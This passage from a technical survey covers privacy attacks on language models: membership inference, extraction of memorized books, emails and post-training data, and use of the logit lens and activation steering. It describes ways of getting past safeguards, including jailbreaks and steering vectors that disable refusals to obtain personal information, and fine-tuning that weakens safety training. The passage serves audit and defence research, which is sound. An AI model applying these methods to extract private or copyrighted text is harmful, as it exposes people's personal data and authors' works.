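Other methods use different internal values. *LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) averages the activations at each layer over a text's tokens and trains a small classifier, called a probe, for each layer. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, the numbers that set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. It measures how attention patterns change between layers and how they shift when a few tokens are deleted or replaced.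 *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights by one step in the direction that raises the loss on the text, then measures how far the outputs and activations move.

| Attack | Model | Test data | AUC with internal values | Best output-only AUC | Are members and non-members comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, gradients | Pythia, 1 billion weights | The Pile | 0.786 | 0.694 | Yes |
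| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, activations | Pythia, 12 billion | Seven kinds of text from the Pile | 0.61 | 0.58 | Nearly |
| Zaree and colleagues, attention | Llama, 13 billion | WikiMIA | 0.996 | 0.922 | No, the dates differ |
| Zaree and colleagues, attention | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Seven kinds of text from the Pile | 0.87 | 0.70 | Probably not |
| Ranjan and colleagues, drift | Llama 3.2, 1 billion, fine-tuned | Questions and answers from WikiMIA | 0.960 | 0.844 | No, the answers are false or too recent |

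The highest scores are the weakest evidence of memorization. On WikiMIA, the activation probes had an AUC of 0.99, but a blind test had already reached 0.987. The attention attack's near-perfect result on the same benchmark is therefore also very weak evidence.

Its result on the Pile is harder to judge. The benchmark comes from Duan and colleagues, who filtered some versions more strictly than others for overlap with the training data, and strict filtering inflates scores. On code from GitHub, the plain loss has an AUC of 0.68 in the least filtered version and 0.88 in the strictest, according to the scores that Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues reprint. Zaree and colleagues report 0.88 for a nearly identical attack, so they probably used a strict version. Their most interesting result is on general web text, where the filter raises scores less. The attention attack had an AUC of 0.71 on that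 text, and the best output-only attack had 0.54.

Ranjan and colleagues use questions about later events or questions with wrong answers as non-members, although they describe members and non-members as coming from the same distribution. A model can assign a low probability to a wrong answer without having trained on the right one. The step that gives the method its name adds little, since removing every measurement taken after it lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950 on Llama and by a similar amount on the other two models.

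The activation probes had a fairer test on the least filtered version of the Pile benchmark. The scores in the table are averages over seven kinds of text, with the best output-only attack chosen separately for each, and the probes' gain over those attacks is about 0.04. Even this may overstate the advantage, because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report the best of dozens of layers, chosen on the same 400 texts they used for scoring. Selecting a layer that scored highest partly by chance could account for much of a gain this size.

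That leaves the gradient attack as the best evidence that internal access helps. Its members and non-members came from the Pile's own training and validation sets. The attack's AUC was 0.25 higher than the best of the usual output-only scores, which reached 0.539, but its classifier was trained on 20,000 labelled examples, while the usual scores used none. Wang and colleagues also built a version that needs only token probabilities. With enough of these, an attacker can work out the model's last layer, up to an unknown change of coordinates, and then compute the gradient for that layer alone. With the same number of labelled examples, this version had an AUC of 0.694, so more than half of the 0.25 gain didn't require white-box access.

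The difference is larger among the most confident guesses. At a 1% false positive rate, a neural network trained on the full set of gradient sizes found 24.3% of members, while the version limited to token probabilities found 1.9%. If one in a hundred candidates is a member, a text flagged by the first attack has about a 20% chance of being a member, compared with about 2% for the second.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, a trained classifier will use any difference between the two groups, including differences in the text itself, and the paper includes no blind test to rule that out. Second, the simpler of the two classifiers had an AUC of 0.79 at 1.4 billion weights, 0.56 at 2.8 billion and 0.78 at 6.9 billion. Memorization is unlikely to fall and then rise like this as models get larger, since the Pythia models all trained on the same data.

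A dishonest auditor would also need examples labelled as members or non-members of the training data. SAFR AI Lab's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, a summary of the same work, puts the minimum at about 1,000 and suggests that a developer could supply these and the weights instead of disclosing the whole dataset. Without the developer's help, an attacker can easily guess some members, since most models train on Wikipedia, but comparable non-members are harder to identify. Using newer articles as non-members may produce a classifier that detects an article's date rather than whether the model trained on it.

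### Fine-tuning data

Attacks on outputs can identify fine-tuning data so well that internal access adds little. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia and Llama models for one pass over 1,000 texts, then divided the fine-tuned model's loss on each text by the original model's loss. SAFR AI Lab reports that this ratio had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 and found about 95% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The attacker needs token probabilities from both models but no gradients or activations.

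Chen and colleagues' window attack found only 14.6% of members at the same false positive rate. Their members and non-members came from the same specialized datasets, so fine-tuning made both groups easier to predict. The Pile is much more varied, so learning 1,000 of its texts probably does less to make the others easier to predict. A hospital's notes resemble Chen and colleagues' data more closely. Internal access could strengthen membership inference on such data, but none of the white-box attacks above was tested on it.

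Wang and colleagues also used the loss ratio to extract text. They gave the fine-tuned model the first 50 tokens of a training text, sampled 20 continuations and kept the one with the best ratio. For Llama with 7 billion weights, that continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.6% of texts after one pass over the data, 9.8% after two, 60.2% after three and 90.2% after four. After one pass, the attack could identify most members but extract almost none of them, so a developer who stops there limits extraction much more than membership inference.

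The attacker may need fewer than 50 tokens to start from. After two passes, for nearly 30% of texts, the largest models had a better than one in ten chance of producing the next 25 tokens correctly from only the first two. If each record in a hospital's dataset began with the patient's name, an attacker might need only the name. This attack also needs no internal access.

Internal values may be more useful for picking memorized passages out of a pretrained model's output. Wang and colleagues mixed the true continuation of a training text with 20 that Pythia had generated, then tested whether their classifiers could identify the true one. Gradient classifiers trained to detect members succeeded 15% to 22% of the time, while versions retrained to tell real continuations from generated ones succeeded about 90% of the time. However, a classifier can recognize human writing whether or not a model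 memorized it, and the researchers had inserted the true continuation themselves. In a similar test on GPT-2, Zaree and colleagues found that their attention score correlated at 0.48 with how closely an output matched the real text, compared with 0.32 for the best score based on outputs. They calculated these correlations from the 1,000 closest and 1,000 least close matches, and using only the extremes tends to raise correlations.

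### How much exposure internal access adds

For pretraining data, the two fairest tests suggest that gradients and activations raise the AUC by 0.04 to 0.09 over attacks that use token probabilities. It would still be unclear whether most individual texts were in the training data. The gain could be much larger for the small share of texts that an attack flags most confidently, but the evidence for this comes from one set of experiments with models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Internal access also reduces the computation that attacks need. Wang and colleagues ran all their pretraining attacks in about three days on a single graphics processor, far less computation than LiRA would need.

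For fine-tuning data, gradients and activations probably add very little where the loss ratio already identifies nearly every member. Where it doesn't, the gain is unknown. An auditor who receives the models from before and after fine-tuning may also be able to compute a loss ratio that customers can't, because many commercial chatbots don't show full token probabilities and the earlier model may never have been released. This could strengthen membership inference more than any other access an audit provides. A developer could prevent it by withholding the earlier model while still letting the auditor use gradients and activations from the final one.

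No published experiment isolates what the internal values contribute. Such an experiment would draw members and non-members from the same shuffled data, as CheckMIABench does, and train the same kind of classifier on the same labelled examples three times: on the text alone, on token probabilities, and on token probabilities together with gradients and activations. The difference in performance between the second and third classifiers would measure the contribution of internal access. The text-only classifier would serve as a blind test, checking whether members and non-members can be told apart without the model. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% would take tens of thousands of non-members, because at that rate 2,000 would produce only about two false alarms. Researchers could run the experiment on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and repeat it after fine-tuning the model on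 a specialized dataset such as medical notes.

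## Extracting memorized text by sampling

Extraction gets a model to output text that it memorized. Unlike membership inference, which only tests text that the attacker already has, it can reveal a letter or a phone number that the attacker has never seen. The basic method is to prompt the model repeatedly and read the outputs, which requires no special access. An auditor may still do better than a customer, because token probabilities can replace thousands of attempts and a model is easier to prompt without the public product's filters and formatting.

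### The odds of reproducing a passage

Researchers call a passage extractable if an attacker who lacks the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it. A passage is discoverable if the model completes it correctly when given its actual opening. In the standard test of discoverability, a researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it outputs the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats the amount of discoverable text as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and the amount that practical attacks extract as a loose lower bound.

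Even the upper bound can be too low, because the standard test misses some memorized text. The test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave a Pythia model with 12 billion weights the first 50 tokens of a training passage. The model ranked the correct token first for the next 36 positions and second for the one after that. The greedy output departed from the passage there, so the test counted the passage as not memorized. Chatbots usually sample instead, choosing at random among likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation, or about once in six attempts.

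Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability, an approach called probabilistic extraction. For an opening c and a continuation of m tokens, the chance that a single sample is exactly right is the product of the token probabilities:

p = Π p_θ(x_i | c, x_1, …, x_{i−1}), for i from 1 to m.

The chance of producing the continuation at least once in n independent samples is

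1 − (1 − p)^n,

so an attacker who wants a chance of at least q needs

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p).

If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, then p is about 7.7%, and 29 samples give a 90% chance of producing the passage. If each token has a probability of 0.8, p is only about 0.0014%, and a 90% chance takes about 160,000 samples. Shorter secrets take far fewer samples: at 0.8 per token, a ten-token string, perhaps a phone number, takes 21.

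An auditor who sees token probabilities can calculate p without sampling, by running the model once over the opening and the true continuation and multiplying the probabilities of the continuation's tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut against 1,000 real samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed. In the harder example above, the auditor learns from one query what a customer would need about 160,000 queries to observe.

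This is the clearest added exposure from grey-box access, but the auditor must already have the passage. The calculation confirms that the model memorized a known text, which might help an author in a copyright dispute. It doesn't reveal any text the auditor couldn't already read, and recovering unknown text requires a search.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, trace the usual attack to 2021 work on GPT-2 by Carlini and colleagues. Carlini's group had the model generate a large amount of text, then used membership scores to pick out the passages most likely to be training data. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, report that such attacks have recovered hundreds of exact training passages, some of them rare and sensitive.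 In 2023, Carlini's group reported that extraction succeeds more often when the model is larger, the passage is repeated in the training data, or the prompt includes more of the preceding text.

Also in 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from a range of models. ChatGPT was harder, because a model trained for conversation tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. They got around this by asking it to repeat a single word forever, which eventually made it output unrelated training text. The attack didn't require the opening of a passage, so it could reveal text they had never seen. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted output as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched a large collection of text that was probably in that data.

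### Whole books

A model can have a low average extraction rate and still have memorized a few works completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead measured extraction for individual works, testing 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They slid a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would reproduce the second half of the window when given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

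By this measure, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was in its training data. For most of the 200 books, extracted passages covered less than 2% of the text. But passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the coverage was under 0.4%. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular book the model memorized.

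Cooper and colleagues then tried to generate all of *Harry Potter* in one run. They used beam search, which keeps several partial continuations, extends each with likely next tokens and retains the most probable results. They started from the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. D", generated 50 tokens at a time and fed the output back in as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they also supplied the chapter headings, but no other text from the book. The output was almost identical to the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

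To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the window test on books published after Llama's training ended. In one of these books, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. A threshold of one in a thousand is therefore very conservative for passages of this length.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether paying customers could do something similar with four commercial models. In August and September 2025, they gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, told it to continue word for word, and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

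| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation queries | Jailbreak needed to start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

By comparison, the longest exact string that Nasr's group had extracted from ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters. The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them by risk. The book was also a favorable case for extraction, since most of the tests recovered 10% or less. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, and all four models failed to continue even its opening. All four are now more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

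For the first three models in the table, an auditor could extract little more than a customer could already obtain for at most $120. GPT-4.1, however, refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4% reflects the refusal and is a poor measure of how much of the book it had memorized. An auditor with a version that doesn't refuse could find out, and might recover much more of the book than a customer could. This added exposure would require only black-box access, not token probabilities or weights.

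### Searching for near-exact copies

The standard test requires an exact match, so it misses the leak when a model reproduces a private letter with one comma missing. Allowing for such differences takes a lot of computation, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with two tokens changed. Estimating their combined probability by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

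*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to roughly that of generating 20 samples. Its search keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of all the continuations found that are within five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) of the true text. The sum is a lower bound on the risk, since the search may miss some near-exact copies.

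The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 was tested on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. An extraction counted if its probability was at least 0.1%, except with greedy decoding, which either succeeds or fails.

| Method | Share of passages extracted |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, exact match | 0.61% |
| Beam search, exact match | 1.42% |
| Greedy decoding, up to five edits | 1.62% |
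| Beam search, up to five edits | 2.57% |

On 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training ended, the rates stayed close to zero, so looser matching didn't create many false alarms. The standard test missed about three-quarters of the passages the new method found. On *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-exact copies added 76 extractable passages for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-weight version. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

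The basic version of this search uses the true text only in the final comparison, so an attacker who had only the opening could run it and read the most probable continuations. For a passage with a probability of 0.1%, sampling needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of success, while the search takes about as much compute as 20 attempts. The search could still miss the passage, and the attacker would have to judge which continuation was real.

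Beam search needs the probabilities of likely next tokens, which an auditor with grey-box access could see but the customers in Ahmed and colleagues' tests couldn't. With these probabilities, an auditor could extract unknown text using far fewer queries. This matters most for passages that a model would rarely produce by chance, because a customer can already extract the easier ones.

### Separating memorized text from good guesses

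A short match may be a coincidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from articles written after the training ended. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and one new passage, whose matching text had also been in the training data.

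Elaborate prompts can also falsely suggest memorization. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and treats success as evidence that the model memorized it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 output a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have memorized because its training had ended long before.

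Morris and colleagues questioned whether extraction is evidence of memorization, since models can also complete text they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of this "unseen" text probably had near-duplicates in the training data, and that researchers can solve the problem by comparing training text with similar new text. Both groups want to subtract what a model could predict from general knowledge, so their disagreement is smaller than it sounds. For 50-token passages, the comparisons with new text leave little doubt that most exact matches are memorized.

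The same comparison shows that token probabilities can reveal much more memorization than sampling. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers used a recent book by the same author as a control and removed its quotations from older works. They set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability Llama 3.1 gave to any remaining passage. Passages above that threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages that someone could reproduce with 95% certainty in 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%. At the lowest probabilities that still counted as evidence of memorization, sampling a passage would take longer than the age of the universe. An auditor with token probabilities and a copy of the book could show that the model had memorized most of it, while a customer could extract about an eighth by sampling. The share depends on the control, but 55.6% of the book still qualified when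 the researchers raised the threshold 100,000-fold.

An attacker without a copy of the original needs another way to recognize real training text. Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether membership scores could do this. They gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, the openings of 1,000 benchmark passages that each appeared once in its training data. For each opening, they generated 20 continuations and picked the one with the best score. Ranking by plain likelihood picked the true continuation for 50.8% of the passages. None of ten more complicated scores did noticeably better, although several had done better in published membership tests. The benchmark's creators chose passages that were fairly easy to extract, so the success rate would probably be lower on ordinary text.

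An attacker can discard doubtful outputs by setting a minimum score. If the minimum accepts 5% of the wrong continuations, scoring by plain likelihood accepts 37% of the right ones and the best alternative accepts 41%. Nearly nine out of ten accepted outputs would then be real training text, but the attacker would have discarded most of the real text. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the AUC was 0.83 for plain likelihood and 0.64 for a blind test that used only the words. Some of the signal may therefore come from the text itself, but most seems to come from the model.

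A customer who can't see token probabilities can sample repeatedly and check which continuation recurs. This works well for strongly memorized passages but poorly for the rest. An auditor who can see them could rank those remaining passages with a single pass over each candidate.

### Emails and phone numbers

Books are convenient for research because many are known to be in training data and anyone can check the output. Personal data usually recurs less often and comes in shorter pieces. To study personal data, Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The training set had 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 target emails that contained phone numbers. They gave each model the text of a target email up to the phone number and checked whether greedy decoding produced the right digits. The table shows how often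 it did, by the number of copies of the email in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

So a single copy was enough for a third or more of the numbers. Some of these successes may not come from the fine-tuning, because the Enron emails have been public for more than two decades and the original models may have trained on them. The attacker in this test also knew the rest of the email, as a recipient might but a stranger would not. Even a low success rate is useful to an attacker who can check guesses at a phone number or credit card number by other means. Greedy decoding works through an ordinary chat window if the model continues the text, so an auditor may have little advantage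 over an ordinary user here.

Near-exact copies matter less for phone numbers, where one wrong digit makes the number useless, than for the rest of an email. Cooper and colleagues also ran their beam search on Enron emails. The exact text accounted for a much greater share of the total near-exact probability in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones. On *The Great Gatsby*, that share fell as Llama 2 models grew, so larger models don't always reproduce text more precisely. But the email result suggests that tests on small models may understate the risk of exact leaks from large ones.

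The amount of leakage may also depend on the type of model. Luo and colleagues found that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right, leaked substantially less personal data than ordinary language models under comparable prompts.

### Recovering post-training data

Post-training data is often a developer's most valuable text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that outsiders can extract it. The attack uses the chat template, the special markers that developers put around each turn of a conversation. These markers usually first appear in post-training. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it wrote a plausible user question and then answered it. Many of these questions and answers closely resembled examples from the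 post-training data.

The researchers generated a million samples from OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights and compared them with the 939,000 examples in one of its post-training datasets. In an initial test of 100,000 samples, ordinary text matching found almost nothing. Comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, revealed many more close matches. By a cautious estimate, text matching had missed at least nine-tenths of the extractable data. In one match, the question, the correct answer and most of the explanation were the same, but the wrong answer options differed. The embedding similarity was 0.986 and the text similarity 0.699.

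Similarity in meaning is weaker evidence of memorization than an exact match. Post-training datasets contain many standard mathematics problems, and a model that had learned what these problems look like could write one very close to a training example without having memorized it. The researchers chose their threshold of 0.95 by reading examples. They didn't compare the outputs with similar problems that the model had never trained on, which would have shown how many matches above 0.95 occur by chance. Embedding scores also tend to be high. The average best match scored 0.892 when the prompt was the opening of the chat template and 0.857 when it was only the marker that starts a document.

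The evidence is more direct for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers to problems. The researchers found exact copies of training questions among the outputs of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. This was surprising because reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to predict the question. Many of the training questions were more probable than before reinforcement learning, with some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

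A competitor might not care whether the recovered examples were exact. Barbero and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original data. The two had similar scores on most tests, such as 0.605 and 0.612 on a broad knowledge test, but on instruction-following the model trained on extracted data scored only 0.503, against 0.662. The experiment shows that much of the commercial value of post-training data can leak through a model's outputs. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from memorized examples, because a model can learn from another model's outputs even if they are entirely new, and because another model, Gemini 2.5, had filtered and processed the samples.

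With a closed model, the company's server adds the template, so a customer can't normally send the opening marker by itself. Barbero and colleagues think an attacker might be able to imitate the marker, but they tested only open models. An auditor who has the weights, or an interface that accepts raw tokens, can send any markers. This adds substantial exposure, which depends more on control over the input than on token probabilities. A developer could prevent this version of the attack by making the interface always add the template, but that would also rule out some legitimate tests.

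### What limits extraction

Most training text is not memorized in a form these attacks can recover. The best method found 2.57% of Wikipedia passages, and most of the 200 books yielded little. Low rates can still produce a lot of text from a huge dataset, and Nasr's group recovered gigabytes. But an attacker who wants one particular document will usually fail.

The attacker often needs the document's opening words as well, and sometimes much more of its text. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the book at a time, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. These figures are a better measure of what the model memorized than of the danger, since someone who can supply 800 tokens before every passage already has the book. The *Harry Potter* run and the chat template attack are more worrying because the attacker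 needs almost none of the text to start.

A model's finite capacity limits how much training text it can leak, but it doesn't protect any particular document. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per weight, so one with 70 billion weights could store more than 100,000 novels the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Repetition has much more influence than capacity on which documents a model memorizes, which is why developers remove duplicates from training data.

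A failed extraction doesn't prove that the text is absent. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model may have memorized a passage even if a given prompt and sampling method fail to extract it. GPT-4.1's refusal after one chapter is a simple example. An auditor who can fine-tune a model or read its activations has other ways to look for text that prompting alone misses.

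## What activations, interpretability tools and fine-tuning reveal

Auditors want internal access largely because a model's outputs can fail to show what it has learned. Some of their tools find dangerous knowledge that safety training has hidden, either by examining the model's internals or by switching off its refusals. Safety training also discourages chat models from reciting training text and discussing people's private lives. A tool that gets past one kind of refusal may also get past the other, even if the auditor doesn't intend it.

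### Reading answers from the middle layers

The activations that one layer of a model passes to the next are its hidden states. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens is a technique that takes this final step early. For the hidden state h_ℓ at layer ℓ, it computes

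p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ),

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result shows which tokens the model would favor if it stopped at that layer. Researchers use the lens to watch an answer take shape. Sometimes a correct answer rises in the middle layers and disappears before the end.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used this effect to recover facts they had deleted from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They started with 587 facts that the model could state correctly, each with a one-token answer. They removed each fact with ROME, which edits a weight matrix in a single layer, so that the model replied with a meaningless word. Then they gathered the most likely tokens from the intermediate layers, up to 20 per question. The deleted answer was among these candidates 38% of the time.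 When they picked only one candidate, by looking for sharp changes in probability between layers, it was the deleted answer 18% of the time.

An ordinary user could recover many of the same facts. By automatically rephrasing each question and sampling 20 answers, Patil and colleagues recovered 29% of the deleted facts, nine percentage points fewer than by reading the hidden states. The difference depended on the method of deletion. When the edit lowered the probability of the true answer instead of substituting a meaningless word, the lens recovered 25% and rephrasing 23%. With MEMIT, a method that edits several layers, and a second set of questions, the lens recovered 89% and rephrasing 29%. In the first test, a defence that makes the model's intermediate predictions as uncertain as possible cut the lens's success to 2.4%. Rephrasing still worked 28% of the time, so an auditor would learn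 more from that model by asking it questions than by reading its activations.

Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since a list of 20 countries will often include the right one. The facts were also public and short. A phone number may take ten tokens, and 20 candidates for each token would give about ten trillion combinations, so the lens would help only if the true token ranked near the top at every position.

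The lens may also reveal little about personal data that a model hasn't suppressed. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) applied it to Phi-2, a small open model they had fine-tuned on emails. When the model was about to output a person's name, the name's probability began to rise only around layer 20, well past the middle of the network, and an auditor could have read the name in the output instead.

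### Steering past a refusal

Steering changes the hidden states instead of reading them. The auditor chooses a direction v in the space of activations and adds it while the model runs,

h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to average the activations on prompts that the model refuses, do the same for prompts that it answers, and subtract one average from the other. Adding or subtracting the result can turn refusals on or off, which lets an auditor see how the model would behave without them.

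In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked models for the sexual orientation of 863 public figures for whom this information was already public, and used steering to try to get answers. Without steering, seven open models answered between 1.5% and 84% of the time. For three of these models, the researchers then trained a simple classifier on each attention head to predict whether the model would refuse. They used the weights of the most accurate classifiers as steering vectors. For each model, the table covers only the people whose orientation it had not disclosed without steering.

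| Model | People tested | Steered model gave an answer | Another model judged an answer factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 769 | 628 (82%) | 505 (66%) |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 301 | 289 (96%) | 260 (86%) |
| GLM-4, 9 billion | 264 | 212 (80%) | 146 (55%) |

These rates exaggerate the leak. Nakka and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings and counted a success if any of them worked. The question has only a few likely answers, so 66 attempts would often include the right one by chance, and an attacker wouldn't know which attempt to believe. The researchers stopped checking answers by hand once they had confirmed ten people per model. However, some confirmed answers also named the person's partner, which is much harder to guess. The researchers didn't compare steering with ordinary jailbreak prompts, so their results don't show how much internal access added.

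Steering can also recover knowledge that a developer tried to remove, at least when the subject is famous. In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. For each of 62 questions, they replaced the names with ordinary ones, subtracted the activations on the altered versions from those on the original, and added the difference back while the model answered. They sampled 2,000 answers and took the most frequent keyword as the model's answer. The frequency of that keyword distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 without steering and 0.92 with it, compared with 0.98 for Llama 2 without the unlearning.

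The method failed on narrower subjects. On 40 questions about two invented authors, steering almost never made the right answer more frequent, and often made it less frequent. Steering also weakened the false answers that ROME had written over individual facts, but didn't restore the true ones. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model learns the links between Harry Potter and his friends from many books, scripts and articles, whereas it may have learned an author's birthplace from a single sentence. Most private individuals are more like the invented authors, since little text mentions them.

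Marchyok and colleagues looked for a direction that makes a model produce personal data in general. They had the model generate 200,000 texts and marked every email address, phone number or name in them, whether real or invented. Then they used gradients to find vectors that, when added to the first token's activations, made the marked tokens more likely. This required no training data. They then added the vectors and generated another 200,000 texts.

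The researchers tested three models, each fine-tuned on the Enron emails and, separately, on emails between members of the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body. The largest gain came from Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. With optimized prompts alone, it produced 38,411 different names from the Enron emails, and steering raised this to 51,810. But on the consortium's emails, steering cut the number of addresses the same model produced from 3,840 to 273. Steering helped in 27 of 36 comparisons, often by only a few records. Part of the gain may come from the extra effort of finding the vectors, which took 200,000 texts that the unsteered attack didn't get. Still, steering found records that the other attacks missed, and a developer could subtract the same vectors to reduce leakage.

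Marchyok and colleagues could count the real records because they had the emails. An attacker without the emails would have to separate real addresses from invented ones, and membership scores may not help much. *Genesis Steering* (2026), a study of where refusals come from, found that such scores detected individual training examples only weakly, and not at all when members and non-members shared a source and the same system had generated the responses.

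### Searching for prompts with gradients

An attacker can also use gradients to find prompts that make a model recite. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, started from the attack that asks a model to repeat one word forever. With 500 such prompts, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights stopped repeating in 78% of cases, and usually produced nonsense. When it produced memorized text, a run of very uncertain predictions came first. They measured this uncertainty by the entropy of each prediction,

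H_t = −Σ_u p_t(u) log p_t(u),

where p_t(u) is the probability of token u at position t and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when every token is equally likely.

Ko and colleagues then searched for short strings of tokens that kept the average entropy as high as possible. They used gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the entropy, tested the promising ones, kept the best and repeated the process. The resulting prompts were gibberish and contained no training text. The table shows the share of 500 outputs that included at least 50 consecutive tokens from a large collection of public training datasets.

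| Prompt | Llama 1, 65 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion | OLMo, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat a word | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Repeated end-of-text markers | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| 20 random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Tokens optimized for entropy | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

Optimizing the tokens with gradients roughly doubled the extraction rate on the two large models compared with random tokens, which require no internal access. On OLMo, it raised the rate fivefold, but only from six outputs to 30. The rates count outputs, so a passage that appeared in several outputs would count several times. Much of the leaked text was highly structured, such as factual summaries and software metadata. An attacker can't choose which text comes out.

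Ko and colleagues regard sustained uncertainty as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of leak. Extraction in general doesn't require it, because a model given the opening words of a memorized passage can complete it with high confidence from the first token.

Before attacking chat models, Ko and colleagues had to fine-tune them on questions paired with answers to other questions, to weaken their safety training and confuse them. Optimized prompts then produced exact copies in 3.0% of outputs from the chat version of Llama 2, 6.0% from Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and 2.8% from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Counting copies with up to ten mismatched tokens raised the rates to 8.6%, 18.8% and 10.6%. No earlier attack exceeded 1.4% for exact copies on any of the three models.

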